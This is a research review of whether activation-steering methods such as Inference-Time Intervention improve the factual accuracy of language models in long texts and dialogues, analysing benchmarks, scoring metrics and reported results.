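# Do hidden-state interventions for factuality work beyond short answers, in dialogue and long texts?

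## What hidden-state interventions are, and why long texts and dialogues are a different test

A hidden-state intervention changes a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each word, while the model produces text. It leaves the weights learned in training unchanged. Researchers also call this activation steering, and they have used it to alter sentiment, style and other traits as well as accuracy. This report is about whether shifting the activations in a chosen direction makes a model's statements true more often.

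The best-known results come from short questions. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method that shifts the output of selected components inside the model, raised one model's score on a test of common misconceptions, where each answer is a phrase or a sentence. But people also ask chatbots for biographies, explanations of a diagnosis and summaries of long reports, and then ask follow-up questions. A method that works on short questions may not work on these requests, partly because of how models write.

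### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

A transformer, the design behind current language models, reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention, carried out by parallel units called attention heads, to mix in information from earlier tokens. It then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The text so far, including both the user's words and the model's own, is called the prefix.

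In every layer, attention uses a key and a value vector computed from each token's hidden state. The better a later token matches the key, the more of the value it takes in. The software stores both vectors in a key-value cache, which each new token reads, so the model doesn't have to recompute the whole prefix each time. A change to one token's hidden state can therefore affect later tokens.

Nobody can read a hidden state by eye, but a small classifier often can. To train such a probe, researchers collect statements with known labels ("Paris is the capital of France", "Lyon is the capital of France"), run them through the model, and record the hidden state h at one layer, usually on the last token. They then fit a formula such as

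probability of "true" = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are the fitted numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Finally they check the probe on statements that they left out of the fitting. High accuracy there means that the hidden state carries information that goes along with truth. Whether the model uses that information when it picks words is a separate matter. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, insists on this gap and recommends controls for it: matched statements with the labels reversed, paraphrases that keep the fact, and pushes of the same size in random directions.

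A steering vector turns reading into writing. The usual recipe takes the average hidden state over one class of examples and subtracts the average over another:

v = mean of h over true examples − mean of h over false examples

During generation the software replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where α, the intervention strength, sets how far the state moves. If hidden states had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) while false ones averaged (1, 1), then v would be (2, 0), and α = 0.5 would move a state of (1, 4) to (2, 4). With a small α nothing much happens. With a very large one the text stops making sense, and so papers usually try several values and pick one on a validation set.

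The examples used to build v determine which property it captures, and the literature is easy to misread because factuality, honesty and faithfulness are different properties. Factuality concerns whether a statement is true. Honesty concerns whether the model reports what it represents as true, or what the prompt told it. A model that absorbed a popular myth in training can therefore repeat it honestly. A vector built from "answer truthfully" and "tell a lie" prompts may stop a model from lying about something in its instructions without correcting any of the wrong dates in the biographies it writes. Faithfulness concerns whether a supplied document supports the statement. Huang points out that if a passage names the previous holder of an office, copying that name is faithful to the passage but may be false today.

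### Which tokens the edit touches

Huang sorts methods by what they change: the evidence in the prompt, the hidden states, the token probabilities, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision to answer at all. Of the 116 works in the review, 48 belong to the hidden-state family, and 29 of those date from 2026. The review deliberately emphasised steering, so these counts are a poor guide to the field as a whole.

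One distinction is between fixed and state-dependent edits. A fixed edit adds the same αv at every token, even in methods that first filter v, for example to remove the part that reflects topic or style. A state-dependent edit varies with h. In Huang's notation it has the form B·a(h), where the columns of B are a handful of directions and a(h) is a set of coefficients recomputed from each state. A simpler version keeps the single vector v and uses a probe to determine whether, or how strongly, to add it. This version can leave a harmless token unchanged, but whenever it acts, it moves the state along the same line.

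Interventions also differ in whether they edit the prompt or the answer, so two papers can use the same vector at the same layer and still test rather different interventions. The hidden state of the prompt's last token produces the first token of the reply, so an edit there covers all of a one-word reply. In a biography, that edit acts directly on one token out of hundreds and influences the rest only through that token and the cached keys and values it changes. Editing every prompt token has a broader effect because it changes the keys and values stored for the whole prompt before the model writes anything. Editing each generated token repeats the intervention at every step, or roughly 650 times for 500 words of English.

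### Scoring a page instead of a phrase

A short answer to a question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" can be marked right or wrong, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. A page of text can mix true and false statements, so evaluators check its claims separately. FActScore, a 2023 metric that much later work builds on, uses a language model to split a text into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information, and then checks each claim against Wikipedia. The text's factual precision is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports.

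These checks also make mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with full internet access label 786 claims from generated biographies, and compared the majority verdict with three automatic evaluators. FActScore matched the majority verdict on 70% of claims. SAFE, which rewrites each claim so that it stands alone and then runs several Google searches, matched it on 84%, but took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per response. Their own tool, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and then a single search, reached 89%. FActScore erred mainly because it consulted only one Wikipedia page. For example, it marked a correct claim about who directed one of the actor Lanny Flaherty's films as unsupported, because the director is named on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. An intervention could therefore appear to make a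 model more truthful when it only kept the model closer to the subject's own page.

A bigger problem is that precision rewards saying less. A single correct sentence scores 100%, while an answer with 45 correct claims and 5 wrong ones scores 90%, even though most readers would prefer the more detailed answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with factual precision as the reward learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail can also backfire. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by stating that he is an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward combined precision, the logarithm of the number of correct claims, and a judge's comparison with the original model's answer. Training on it raised precision by an average of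 23 points across six benchmarks and increased the number of correct claims by 23%. This method retrains the model rather than steering it, but the result shows that precision can improve without a loss of content.

Later metrics include the number of correct claims in the score. VeriScore, as described in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), combines precision P, the number of supported claims S divided by all claims, with recall R = min(S/K, 1), where K is the number of correct claims expected from a good answer in that domain. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). With K set at 30 for illustration, the one-sentence answer drops to about 0.06 and the 50-claim answer gets 0.95. This heavily penalizes cautious models. In Luo and colleagues' tests on five long-form benchmarks, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B averaged 65.6 unmodified and 30.2 under a baseline method that has it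 abstain when it is likely to be wrong. If a steering paper reports precision without the number of correct claims, readers can't tell whether the model became more accurate or just made fewer claims.

A given accuracy also means something different in a longer text. For example, suppose a text contains 30 claims, each right or wrong independently of the others.

| Accuracy per claim | Expected errors in 30 claims | Chance of no error at all |
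|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |

Halving the error rate with an intervention would be an excellent result on short questions, but it still leaves at least one mistake in about four texts out of five. Real errors are not independent, however. A model may get nearly everything right about a famous person and a good deal wrong about an obscure one, and this clustering makes flawless texts more common than the table suggests at the same average accuracy.

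### What changes when the answer gets longer

Long texts and dialogues differ from short answers as a test of steering in three ways. Errors are scattered over many tokens, earlier errors become part of the context for later tokens, and the effects of an edit repeated at every token can accumulate. Recent measurements on unsteered models give some idea of how much the first two matter.

In a short answer, the risk of error is mostly in a name or a number. A biography has dozens of such places, with long stretches between them where no fact is at stake. A fixed edit has to help at all the risky tokens and do no harm at the rest. The error rate can also rise with length. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500, so the error rate rose from 5.5% to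 9.5%. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9% over the same range.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues had the model write a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on early life, and increased the length of the earlier section from 100 to about 400 words. Precision in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%, so the longer context did not explain the decline. Accuracy depended instead on how much the model had to write on one subject. At the same total length, 400 words on a single topic were 2.3 to 2.9 points less accurate than 200 words on each of two. They conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts and continues with less reliable ones. The evidence comes from a single model and is indirect, since nobody inspected what GPT-4o had stored. If the conclusion holds, it limits what steering can do, because adding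 a vector supplies no new facts. Steering might make the model choose safer claims or stop earlier, but the number of correct claims would then fall.

Summaries pose a different difficulty because the facts are in the prompt. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, cut long summaries of Wikipedia text into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported each part. With 8,000 tokens of source, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Over sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, its final fifth always scored below the average of the other four, by 3 to 12 points. Mistral-7B showed no steady decline, and at some lengths its opening was the weakest part. Human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, which is evidence against the idea that endings are simply harder to support. Yang and colleagues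 also found that Llama put far more attention on already generated text while writing its last sentence, and that Mistral did not. This is a correlation across a few models, but it suggests a cause other than a shortage of facts, perhaps one that editing hidden states could correct.

The second difference is the prefix, since a model that has written a falsehood must continue from it. Within a single biography, one error mostly doesn't lead to more. Zhao and colleagues altered the first sentence, for instance by changing a birth date, and had GPT-4o continue. The change cut the first sentence's precision from 97% to 83%, but the second sentence's precision fell by only half a percentage point. Over all the sentences after the first, precision was 91.2% with the planted error and 90.8% without it. In unaltered biographies, a wrong claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong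 (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect vanished after that.

Hallucination looks worse in conversations, though how much worse depends on the measure. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025. They required a citation for each factual claim and counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, and fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes, and they did find wrong references from the first turn coming back later. They counted these in research questions, where the share was a modest 4% to 20% of wrong references, depending on the model. But another model wrote each follow-up question, so the rate may instead have risen because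 later questions were harder. Fan and colleagues explain the fall in coding by a change in the questions, which tend to narrow as the conversation goes on.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, removed that confusion by asking the same final question alone and at the end of a conversation of two to five turns, with each model writing its own earlier answers. They used 801 questions from medicine, finance and law. Factual F1, which combines precision and coverage against a reference answer, was lower in conversation for 12 of 13 models, and the drop was significant for 9. It fell from 24.1 to 21.4 for Llama-3.3-70B and from 29.0 to 28.1 for GPT-4o. Contradictions of the reference answer rose significantly in only 3 models, but they were rare to begin with, so a rise was hard to detect. Models also needed more words per correct fact. True statements that the reference omits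 still lower this kind of precision, so some of the fall in F1 is probably due to padding rather than falsehood.

Their follow-up experiments are more informative. When they replaced the earlier answers in 100 finance conversations with correct ones, Qwen-2.5-7B did better on the last question than when it was asked that question on its own. When they planted errors in the previous turn for GPT-4o, its accuracy dropped on questions it had answered well before, most of all when the error concerned the subject of the final question. This is compatible with the biography results, because a wrong birth date has little bearing on someone's career, whereas a wrong account of a drug bears directly on a later question about its dose. So an intervention that prevents an early error in a dialogue may also improve later answers, and one that introduces an early error may also make them worse. A test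 on isolated questions would miss these effects.

The effects of an edit can accumulate as the model writes, which unsteered models can't show. If the software adds αv at layer 15, every layer above it computes that token's keys and values from the altered state and stores them. The next token reads those entries and also receives its own push, and this repeats for hundreds of tokens, or thousands in a long conversation. The accumulated effect may be negligible over ten tokens, so a strength that researchers choose on short answers may not work at the five-hundredth token. Among the open questions, Huang lists a comparison that would vary only which tokens receive the vector, with its training data, the layers and the size of the push held fixed. It would score both the first disputed name and the accuracy of what the model writes later in the answer.

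## Inference-Time Intervention on short questions

The case for steering models towards accuracy rests largely on one method, *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI). Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that a probe on the activations of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, could classify answers as true or false with up to 83% accuracy, yet only about 32% of the answers the model wrote were true. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because random guessing would already give the probe about 50% accuracy. Still, Li and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model contains information about truth that its answers don't reflect, and they designed ITI to make its answers reflect that information.

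Their questions came from *TruthfulQA* by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories. The set targets common misconceptions with questions such as what happens if you walk under a ladder or what Red Bull gives you. A model that imitates human text will often reply "bad luck" and "wings".

### From labelled answers to a constant push

TruthfulQA has about three true and four false reference answers per question. Li and colleagues paired each question with each of its answers, which produced 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token of the answer. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair gives 1,024 small vectors.

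They then trained one probe per head, using four fifths of the pairs for fitting and the rest for checking. Many probes did no better than chance. The best one, in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy. ITI changes only the K = 48 heads with the most accurate probes, less than 5% of the total.

Li and colleagues used the probes to choose the heads, then pushed each head's activations along the difference of means described earlier, computed separately for each head. This changed the model's answers more effectively than pushing along the probe's own weights, even though those weights give the direction that best separates true from false answers. On LLaMA-7B, 30.5% of answers were both true and informative without any edit, compared with 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probe's direction and 42.3% with the difference of means.

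During generation, the attention step of each layer becomes

x′ = x + Σₕ Qₕ (aₕ + α σₕ θₕ)

Here x is the hidden state entering the layer, aₕ is the output of head h, and Qₕ is the matrix that maps this output back to the size of the hidden state. The unit vector θₕ is the head's truthful direction (zero for heads outside the top 48), and σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. The intervention strength α is therefore a number of standard deviations. Li and colleagues chose α = 15 after trying various values on 81 of the questions. If σₕ is 0.1, the edit adds 1.5θₕ to the head's output at every generated token.

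Fifteen standard deviations is a very large shift for a single head. The model still works because each head contributes only a small part of the hidden state. A shift of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed the model's predictions.

ITI adds one constant vector per layer, whatever the text. Li and colleagues point out that storing this vector in the model's bias terms barely slows the model, and they released a version of Llama 2 with the edit built in. A bias applies at every token the layer processes, so such a model also shifts the activations at the prompt's tokens.

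ITI learns its directions at the end of complete answers about a sentence long, but it applies them at every token, including in the middle of a name or a subordinate clause. This mismatch evidently did not do much harm on TruthfulQA. In a biography, most of the edited tokens appear in contexts much less like those where ITI learned the directions.

### The gains on TruthfulQA

Each model wrote an open-ended answer to each question, and two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether it was true and whether it was informative. The main score, true*informative, is the truth rate times the informativeness rate. The last column below is not in the paper; it is the main score divided by the truth rate.

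| Model | True*informative (%) | True (%) | Informative, implied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, using 5% of the questions | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 97 → 89 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 |

Li and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They found the heads and directions on one half of the questions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. Alpaca's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, with almost no loss of informativeness. This result made the method known, though the abstract calls it a gain in truthfulness. Vicuna's truth rate rose by 33 points, but its combined score rose by only 22.5 points because more of its answers were uninformative.

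Prompting LLaMA-7B with example questions and answers from TruthfulQA worked better than ITI with the same amount of data. Li and colleagues report a score of 49.5% for the prompt alone, 43.5% for ITI alone, and 51.4% for the two together. ITI changed the answers the model wrote far more than it changed how probable the model found ready-made true and false answers. Multiple-choice accuracy in this setting rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

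### "I have no comment"

A model can get a perfect truth score by declining every question. Li and colleagues found that increasing the intervention strength, α, produced more true answers but also more replies of "I have no comment". The combined score for truth and informativeness therefore rose with α at first and then fell. They leave the choice of α to the user, who should raise it if false statements would do serious harm and lower it if unhelpful ones would.

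The phrase "I have no comment" came from the prompt. Following standard practice for the benchmark, the instructions told the model to give this reply unless it was completely certain, and one of the worked examples used it to answer a question about the square root of a banana. The edit therefore only had to make the model more likely to give a reply that was already in the prompt.

In a long text, the model has no similarly easy way to avoid each claim. It can decline to write the biography at all, or it can leave out facts and choose vaguer words. Li and colleagues' appendix includes a small example of leaving out facts. Asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the unedited model gave Seattle's rainfall and then named New York and Miami, with figures for both. With ITI, it gave only Seattle's rainfall. The paper lists this as a change from false to true, although the reference answer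 also names Miami.

The same thing could happen on a larger scale in a biography with 24 correct claims and 6 wrong ones. If the intervention makes the model drop five claims of each kind, factual precision rises from 80% to 95%, even though no claim has become more accurate and the reader has lost five correct ones. TruthfulQA's informativeness score limits this somewhat because a refusal fails it, but a shorter biography is still informative by that standard.

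An edit can also raise the truthfulness score by making the text worse. Li and colleagues tried editing individual numbers selected from across all the heads, instead of whole heads. This made 55.3% of answers true, compared with 45.1% for standard ITI in the same comparison, but the combined score was lower (39.2% against 42.3%), and the model became far worse at predicting ordinary web text.

### What counts as true on TruthfulQA

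TruthfulQA tests whether a model resists common myths. Li and colleagues stress that this covers only part of what people mean by truth. Most mistakes a model makes in a biography are different, such as a wrong year or a prize that went to someone else. In these cases no popular falsehood competes with the right answer, and the model may not know the answer.

The benchmark also gives one verdict per answer, which can hide new errors. The unedited LLaMA-7B answered that Salieri killed Mozart. With ITI, it answered that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart and that there was no evidence the two ever met. The appendix lists this as an answer that became true, but the composers lived in Vienna at the same time and knew each other. In another case, the unedited model correctly called Auckland New Zealand's largest city, while the model with ITI called it the capital, and the verdict stayed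 "true". Checking each claim separately would have caught both errors. Li and colleagues compared the automatic judge with human ratings and found that it slightly overestimated truthfulness, though without favouring either version of the model.

The intervention also made some right answers wrong. When a question described a federal Gulf state whose name begins with "United", the unedited model answered the United Arab Emirates, but the edited model answered the United States. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) attributes such errors to applying the same strength everywhere. Later methods avoid this by intervening only when a probe signals an error.

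The probes may also have partly learned how true answers are worded. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer. It used six surface features, including the answers' length and the number of negations and hedges, and labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly without access to the questions. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, a quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly legitimate, since the right response to a myth is often "no". But a direction computed from such answers may partly represent denying and hedging, which helps on a quiz about superstitions but is of little use for getting a date of birth right. Namjoo and colleagues did not examine ITI's directions, so it is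 unknown how much of ITI's gain comes from denying and hedging.

A better-known criticism, that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions can be gamed, matters less here. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could in theory pick the right option in the original multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that such shortcuts arise when a model sees all the options at once. The original procedure scores the probability of each answer separately. ITI's multiple-choice results follow that procedure, and its main results don't use multiple choice.

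TruthfulQA has other flaws that affect the written answers too. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some reference answers are wrong or out of date. *BenchMarker* (2026) sampled TruthfulQA questions and found 47% of them online, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Smaller gains on newer models

In the original tests, the unedited models answered between 32% and 56% of the questions truthfully. Most later models score higher without editing, and several groups have used ITI on them as a baseline for their own methods. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison, testing six instruction-tuned models with free written answers.

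| Model | True (%) | Informative (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.7 → 95.7 | 63.0 → 54.9 | 56.7 → 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1 → 94.9 | 79.2 → 72.4 | 68.9 → 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 → 86.8 | 96.0 → 94.2 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 → 88.4 | 86.3 → 86.8 | 70.6 → 75.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.3 → 86.1 | 73.2 → 90.9 | 58.5 → 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.6 → 90.4 | 39.2 → 56.0 | 27.9 → 46.3 |

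Truth rates rose on all six models, by at most 6 points. The two large improvements in the combined score, both on Gemma models, came almost entirely from more informative answers. The combined score fell on both Llama models. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall on Llama 2 to a "refusal trap", in which a single direction pushes a chat model towards the safe reply it was trained on most. Their counts don't fit this explanation well. Outright refusals fell from 37% to 31% of answers while uninformative answers rose from 37% to 45%, so the edited model apparently became vaguer rather than refusing more often.

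*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) reports a smaller test that kept TruthfulQA out of the training data and found no gain from a reimplemented ITI on Llama 3 8B. On 100 questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 66% to 68%, the share of informative answers fell from 69% to 65%, and the share that were both fell from 59% to 56%. That last difference is three answers, which is within the noise, so the test is better evidence against a large benefit than for harm. Asking the same model to reason step by step before answering raised its score by about 12 points.

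These comparisons depend heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues' judge rated 94% of Llama 2's unedited answers true. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to grade the chat version of Llama 2 7B and reported truthfulness of 56.4% without ITI and 57.6% with it. Informativeness rose slightly with ITI in that test but fell in Wang and colleagues' test. For another method, a small trained add-on that adjusts token probabilities, Sun found a gain of 1 point with one judge and a loss of 21 points with another.

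Multiple-choice results are also inconsistent. In *REAL* (2025), ITI raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26.9% to 32.9% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 39.5% to 30.7%. ITI still affects current small models, but nobody has reproduced a doubling like Alpaca's on them.

### Beyond TruthfulQA, and beyond one sentence

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, with the same K and α, to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (exam questions).

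In all three tests, the model chose among given answers rather than writing its own. For the first two, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and the model was marked correct if it gave the true answer a higher probability. Guessing between the two would score 50%, so on Natural Questions ITI raised the model from slightly below chance to about chance. The results suggest that the directions don't ruin performance on other questions, but they can't show whether a model would write more accurate answers to them.

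Li and colleagues say the most important next step is to test how well ITI generalises to other datasets, "ideally in a more real-world chat setting". Tests on biographies and medical answers came later.

Inference-Time Intervention reports measurements that give a reason to expect trouble as texts get longer. It compares the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text before and after the edit, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For LLaMA-7B in the setting with 5% of the questions, the average was 0.40 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

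Divergences add up over a text. Let P be the original model and Q the edited one. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

D(Q‖P) over the whole text = Σₜ E[ D(Q‖P) for token t, given the prefix ]

where the average E runs over prefixes that the edited model writes. If every token contributes 0.40, an answer of 15 tokens diverges by 6 nats and a text of 400 tokens, roughly 300 words, by 160. Six nats mean that a typical answer from the edited model is about 400 times as likely under that model as under the original (e⁶ ≈ 403). For 160 nats the factor is about 10⁶⁹.

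This calculation is only an illustration. The chain rule requires the divergence on the edited model's own output, but Li and colleagues measured it on web text written by people. The real figure could be higher or lower, and could change over a long answer. The measured divergence also varied with the set-up. A two-fold protocol gave 0.27 for LLaMA-7B, which would make the totals 4 and 108 nats, while Vicuna's 1.41 would make them 21 and 564. More divergence also doesn't necessarily mean more error, since a model edited only to prefer British spelling would drift further from the original with every page. Still, the calculation shows that a strength chosen on one-sentence answers has been tested only where the total change is small.

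Some of the change appears harmful. On the same web text, ITI lowered the probability that LLaMA-7B typically gave to the actual next token by about 27%, and it lowered Vicuna's by more than half. Somewhat worse prediction may not ruin a short answer, but over hundreds of tokens the model has many more chances to pick a wrong word.

### A test in which nothing improved

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest negative result on short questions. Seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, wrote answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. Roy and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the hidden states which answers would be wrong. They then took the difference between the average states for right and wrong answers and added it at a single layer, at the last position before the answer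 begins. They tried six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

This result is a reason not to assume that a signal that can be read from a model's hidden states can also be used to steer it. It agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the probe's direction did worse than the difference of means. It is much weaker evidence against ITI, which edits 48 heads spread over many layers, repeats the edit at every token and pushes by 15 standard deviations. ITI also draws its directions from labelled true and false answers, and it targets misconceptions, where the model may well have the right answer available. Many of the TriviaQA failures probably occurred because the model didn't have the answer, which steering can't fix. The smallest model answered only 13% of the questions correctly. Roy and colleagues limit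 their claim to direct steering at one layer and one position, and list edits at several positions among the things they didn't try.

The signal they steered with was also weak. For Pythia-6.9B, the probe rated a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the model's own output probabilities.

The complete lack of corrections is also suspicious. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers between them, and an edit that changed many of these should have made a few correct by chance. Roy and colleagues report no corrections even when the models sampled their answers at random, which should correct some wrong answers even without steering. Perhaps the edit hardly altered the output, or perhaps the scoring missed some corrections. Counting how many answers changed at all, and running the same random sampling without steering, would help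 distinguish these explanations.

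## The same method on biographies and medical answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran the first test of ITI on longer answers, within months of the method's release. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, they trained two small Llama models to write more accurate paragraphs and used ITI as a baseline. Their comparison is still the most direct evidence on ITI in longer text, because it counts correct and incorrect claims separately.

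### Fitting ITI to atomic claims

The first task was to write short biographies of well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. The second was to answer six questions about each of 200 common medical conditions, such as the usual symptoms of a stroke, with 50 conditions held back for testing. Llama 1 7B generated the training texts, ten per person and six per medical question. Tian and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 on these texts without removing the mistakes. ITI and most of the other methods in the comparison start from these fine-tuned models.

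To adapt ITI, Tian and colleagues split the training texts into atomic claims and used FActScore to label each one correct or incorrect. They trained the probes on these labels and shifted the model's activations in the direction from incorrect claims to correct ones. The directions came from statements about people and diseases, not from the myths in TruthfulQA. This made the test on the new tasks fair to ITI, but the experiment can't show whether directions learned on short questions also work on long answers.

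Some of the earlier mismatch remained because the directions came from single claims, while the edit acts throughout a paragraph. Tian and colleagues also don't report how many attention heads they edited or how strong the edit was, so a better-tuned ITI might have performed better.

The labels were noisy too. Zhao and colleagues found 70% agreement on individual claims. *FActScore* (2023) reports an error rate below 2% for its automatic checker, but that figure is for a model's overall score, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. Probes learn from the individual labels, where the mistakes don't cancel as fully.

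Tian and colleagues compared ITI with three other methods:

- DoLa, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, introduced, leaves the hidden states alone. It computes next-token predictions from an early layer as well as the last one, and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two.
- FactTune-FS trains the model on pairs of its own texts to prefer the one with the higher FActScore.
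- FactTune-MC does the same without an outside source. It turns each claim into a question, samples 20 answers from the model, and takes the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence.

### Where the gains came from

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per text in the 2023 preprint, along with factual precision.

| Model and method | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Precision (%) | Medical: correct | Wrong | Precision (%) |
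|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, fine-tuned | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0 |
| with ITI | 11.67 | 6.69 | 66.9 | 8.91 | 5.16 | 63.3 |
| with DoLa | 11.75 | 3.84 | 75.4 | 8.03 | 5.91 | 57.6 |
| FactTune-FS | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2 | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7 |
| FactTune-MC | 10.59 | 2.94 | 78.3 | 12.31 | 6.88 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5 |
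| with ITI | 18.50 | 5.75 | 76.0 | 10.97 | 4.06 | 73.0 |
| with DoLa | 13.41 | 5.84 | 69.6 | 9.72 | 4.38 | 69.0 |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5 | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3 |
| FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6 | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4 |

ITI raised precision in all four comparisons, by 10.1 and 5.9 points on biographies and by 0.3 and 9.5 points on medical answers. Judged by precision alone, ITI works on paragraphs, though less well than FactTune-FS. The claim counts complicate this conclusion.

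The largest gain was on Llama 1's biographies. The fine-tuned model made 25.94 claims per biography (13.78 correct and 12.16 wrong), and ITI cut this by 29% to 18.36 (11.67 correct and 6.69 wrong). This removed 5.47 wrong claims per biography, but also 2.11 correct ones. Precision, the share of all claims that were correct, rose from 53.1% to 63.6%. The paper's figures are a little higher, probably because they average the precision of each biography instead of pooling all the claims.

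ITI did more than shorten the biographies. Dropping the same number of claims at random would have left about 9.8 correct claims and 8.6 wrong ones, whereas the biographies written with ITI averaged 11.7 and 6.7. Still, none of the gain came from additional correct facts. We also can't tell from the averages whether the model left wrong claims out or replaced some with correct ones, because both reduce the count of wrong claims. Finding out would require matching the claims in the two versions of each biography.

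For Llama 1's medical answers, shortening does explain the whole result. Correct claims fell by 17% and wrong ones by 18%, so precision stayed about the same.

Llama 2's biographies changed in the opposite direction. The edited model made 40% more claims than the unedited one, and about nine in ten of the additional claims were correct. This is ITI's best result in the table, and also the strangest, because nothing in the method should make a model write that much more. The paper doesn't discuss the increase.

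### A second version with smaller gains

Tian and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 2024 conference version of *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They tested more topics, 125 people and 100 medical conditions, but asked only one question per condition. Every figure for ITI changed. The next table shows how ITI changed the fine-tuned model's results in each version of the paper.

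| Model and task | 2023: correct | Wrong | Precision (points) | 2024: correct | Wrong | Precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | −2.11 | −5.47 | +10.1 | +0.14 | −1.30 | +3.4 |
| Llama 2, biographies | +6.31 | +0.56 | +5.9 | −0.17 | −0.93 | +2.5 |
| Llama 1, medical | −1.84 | −1.15 | +0.3 | +0.29 | +1.10 | −6.2 |
| Llama 2, medical | −0.78 | −2.69 | +9.5 | −1.28 | −1.97 | +6.3 |

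ITI's average gain in precision fell from 6.5 points in the first version to 1.5 in the second. FactTune-FS's gain barely changed, from 16.6 points to 15.9, so the new test sets didn't simply make improvement harder. For Llama 1's biographies, the first version's large gain came mostly from comparing ITI with an unusually inaccurate baseline. The fine-tuned model without ITI made 12.16 errors per biography in 2023 but 6.54 in 2024, while the figure with ITI fell only from 6.69 to 5.24. The large increase in correct claims in Llama 2's biographies disappeared in the second version.

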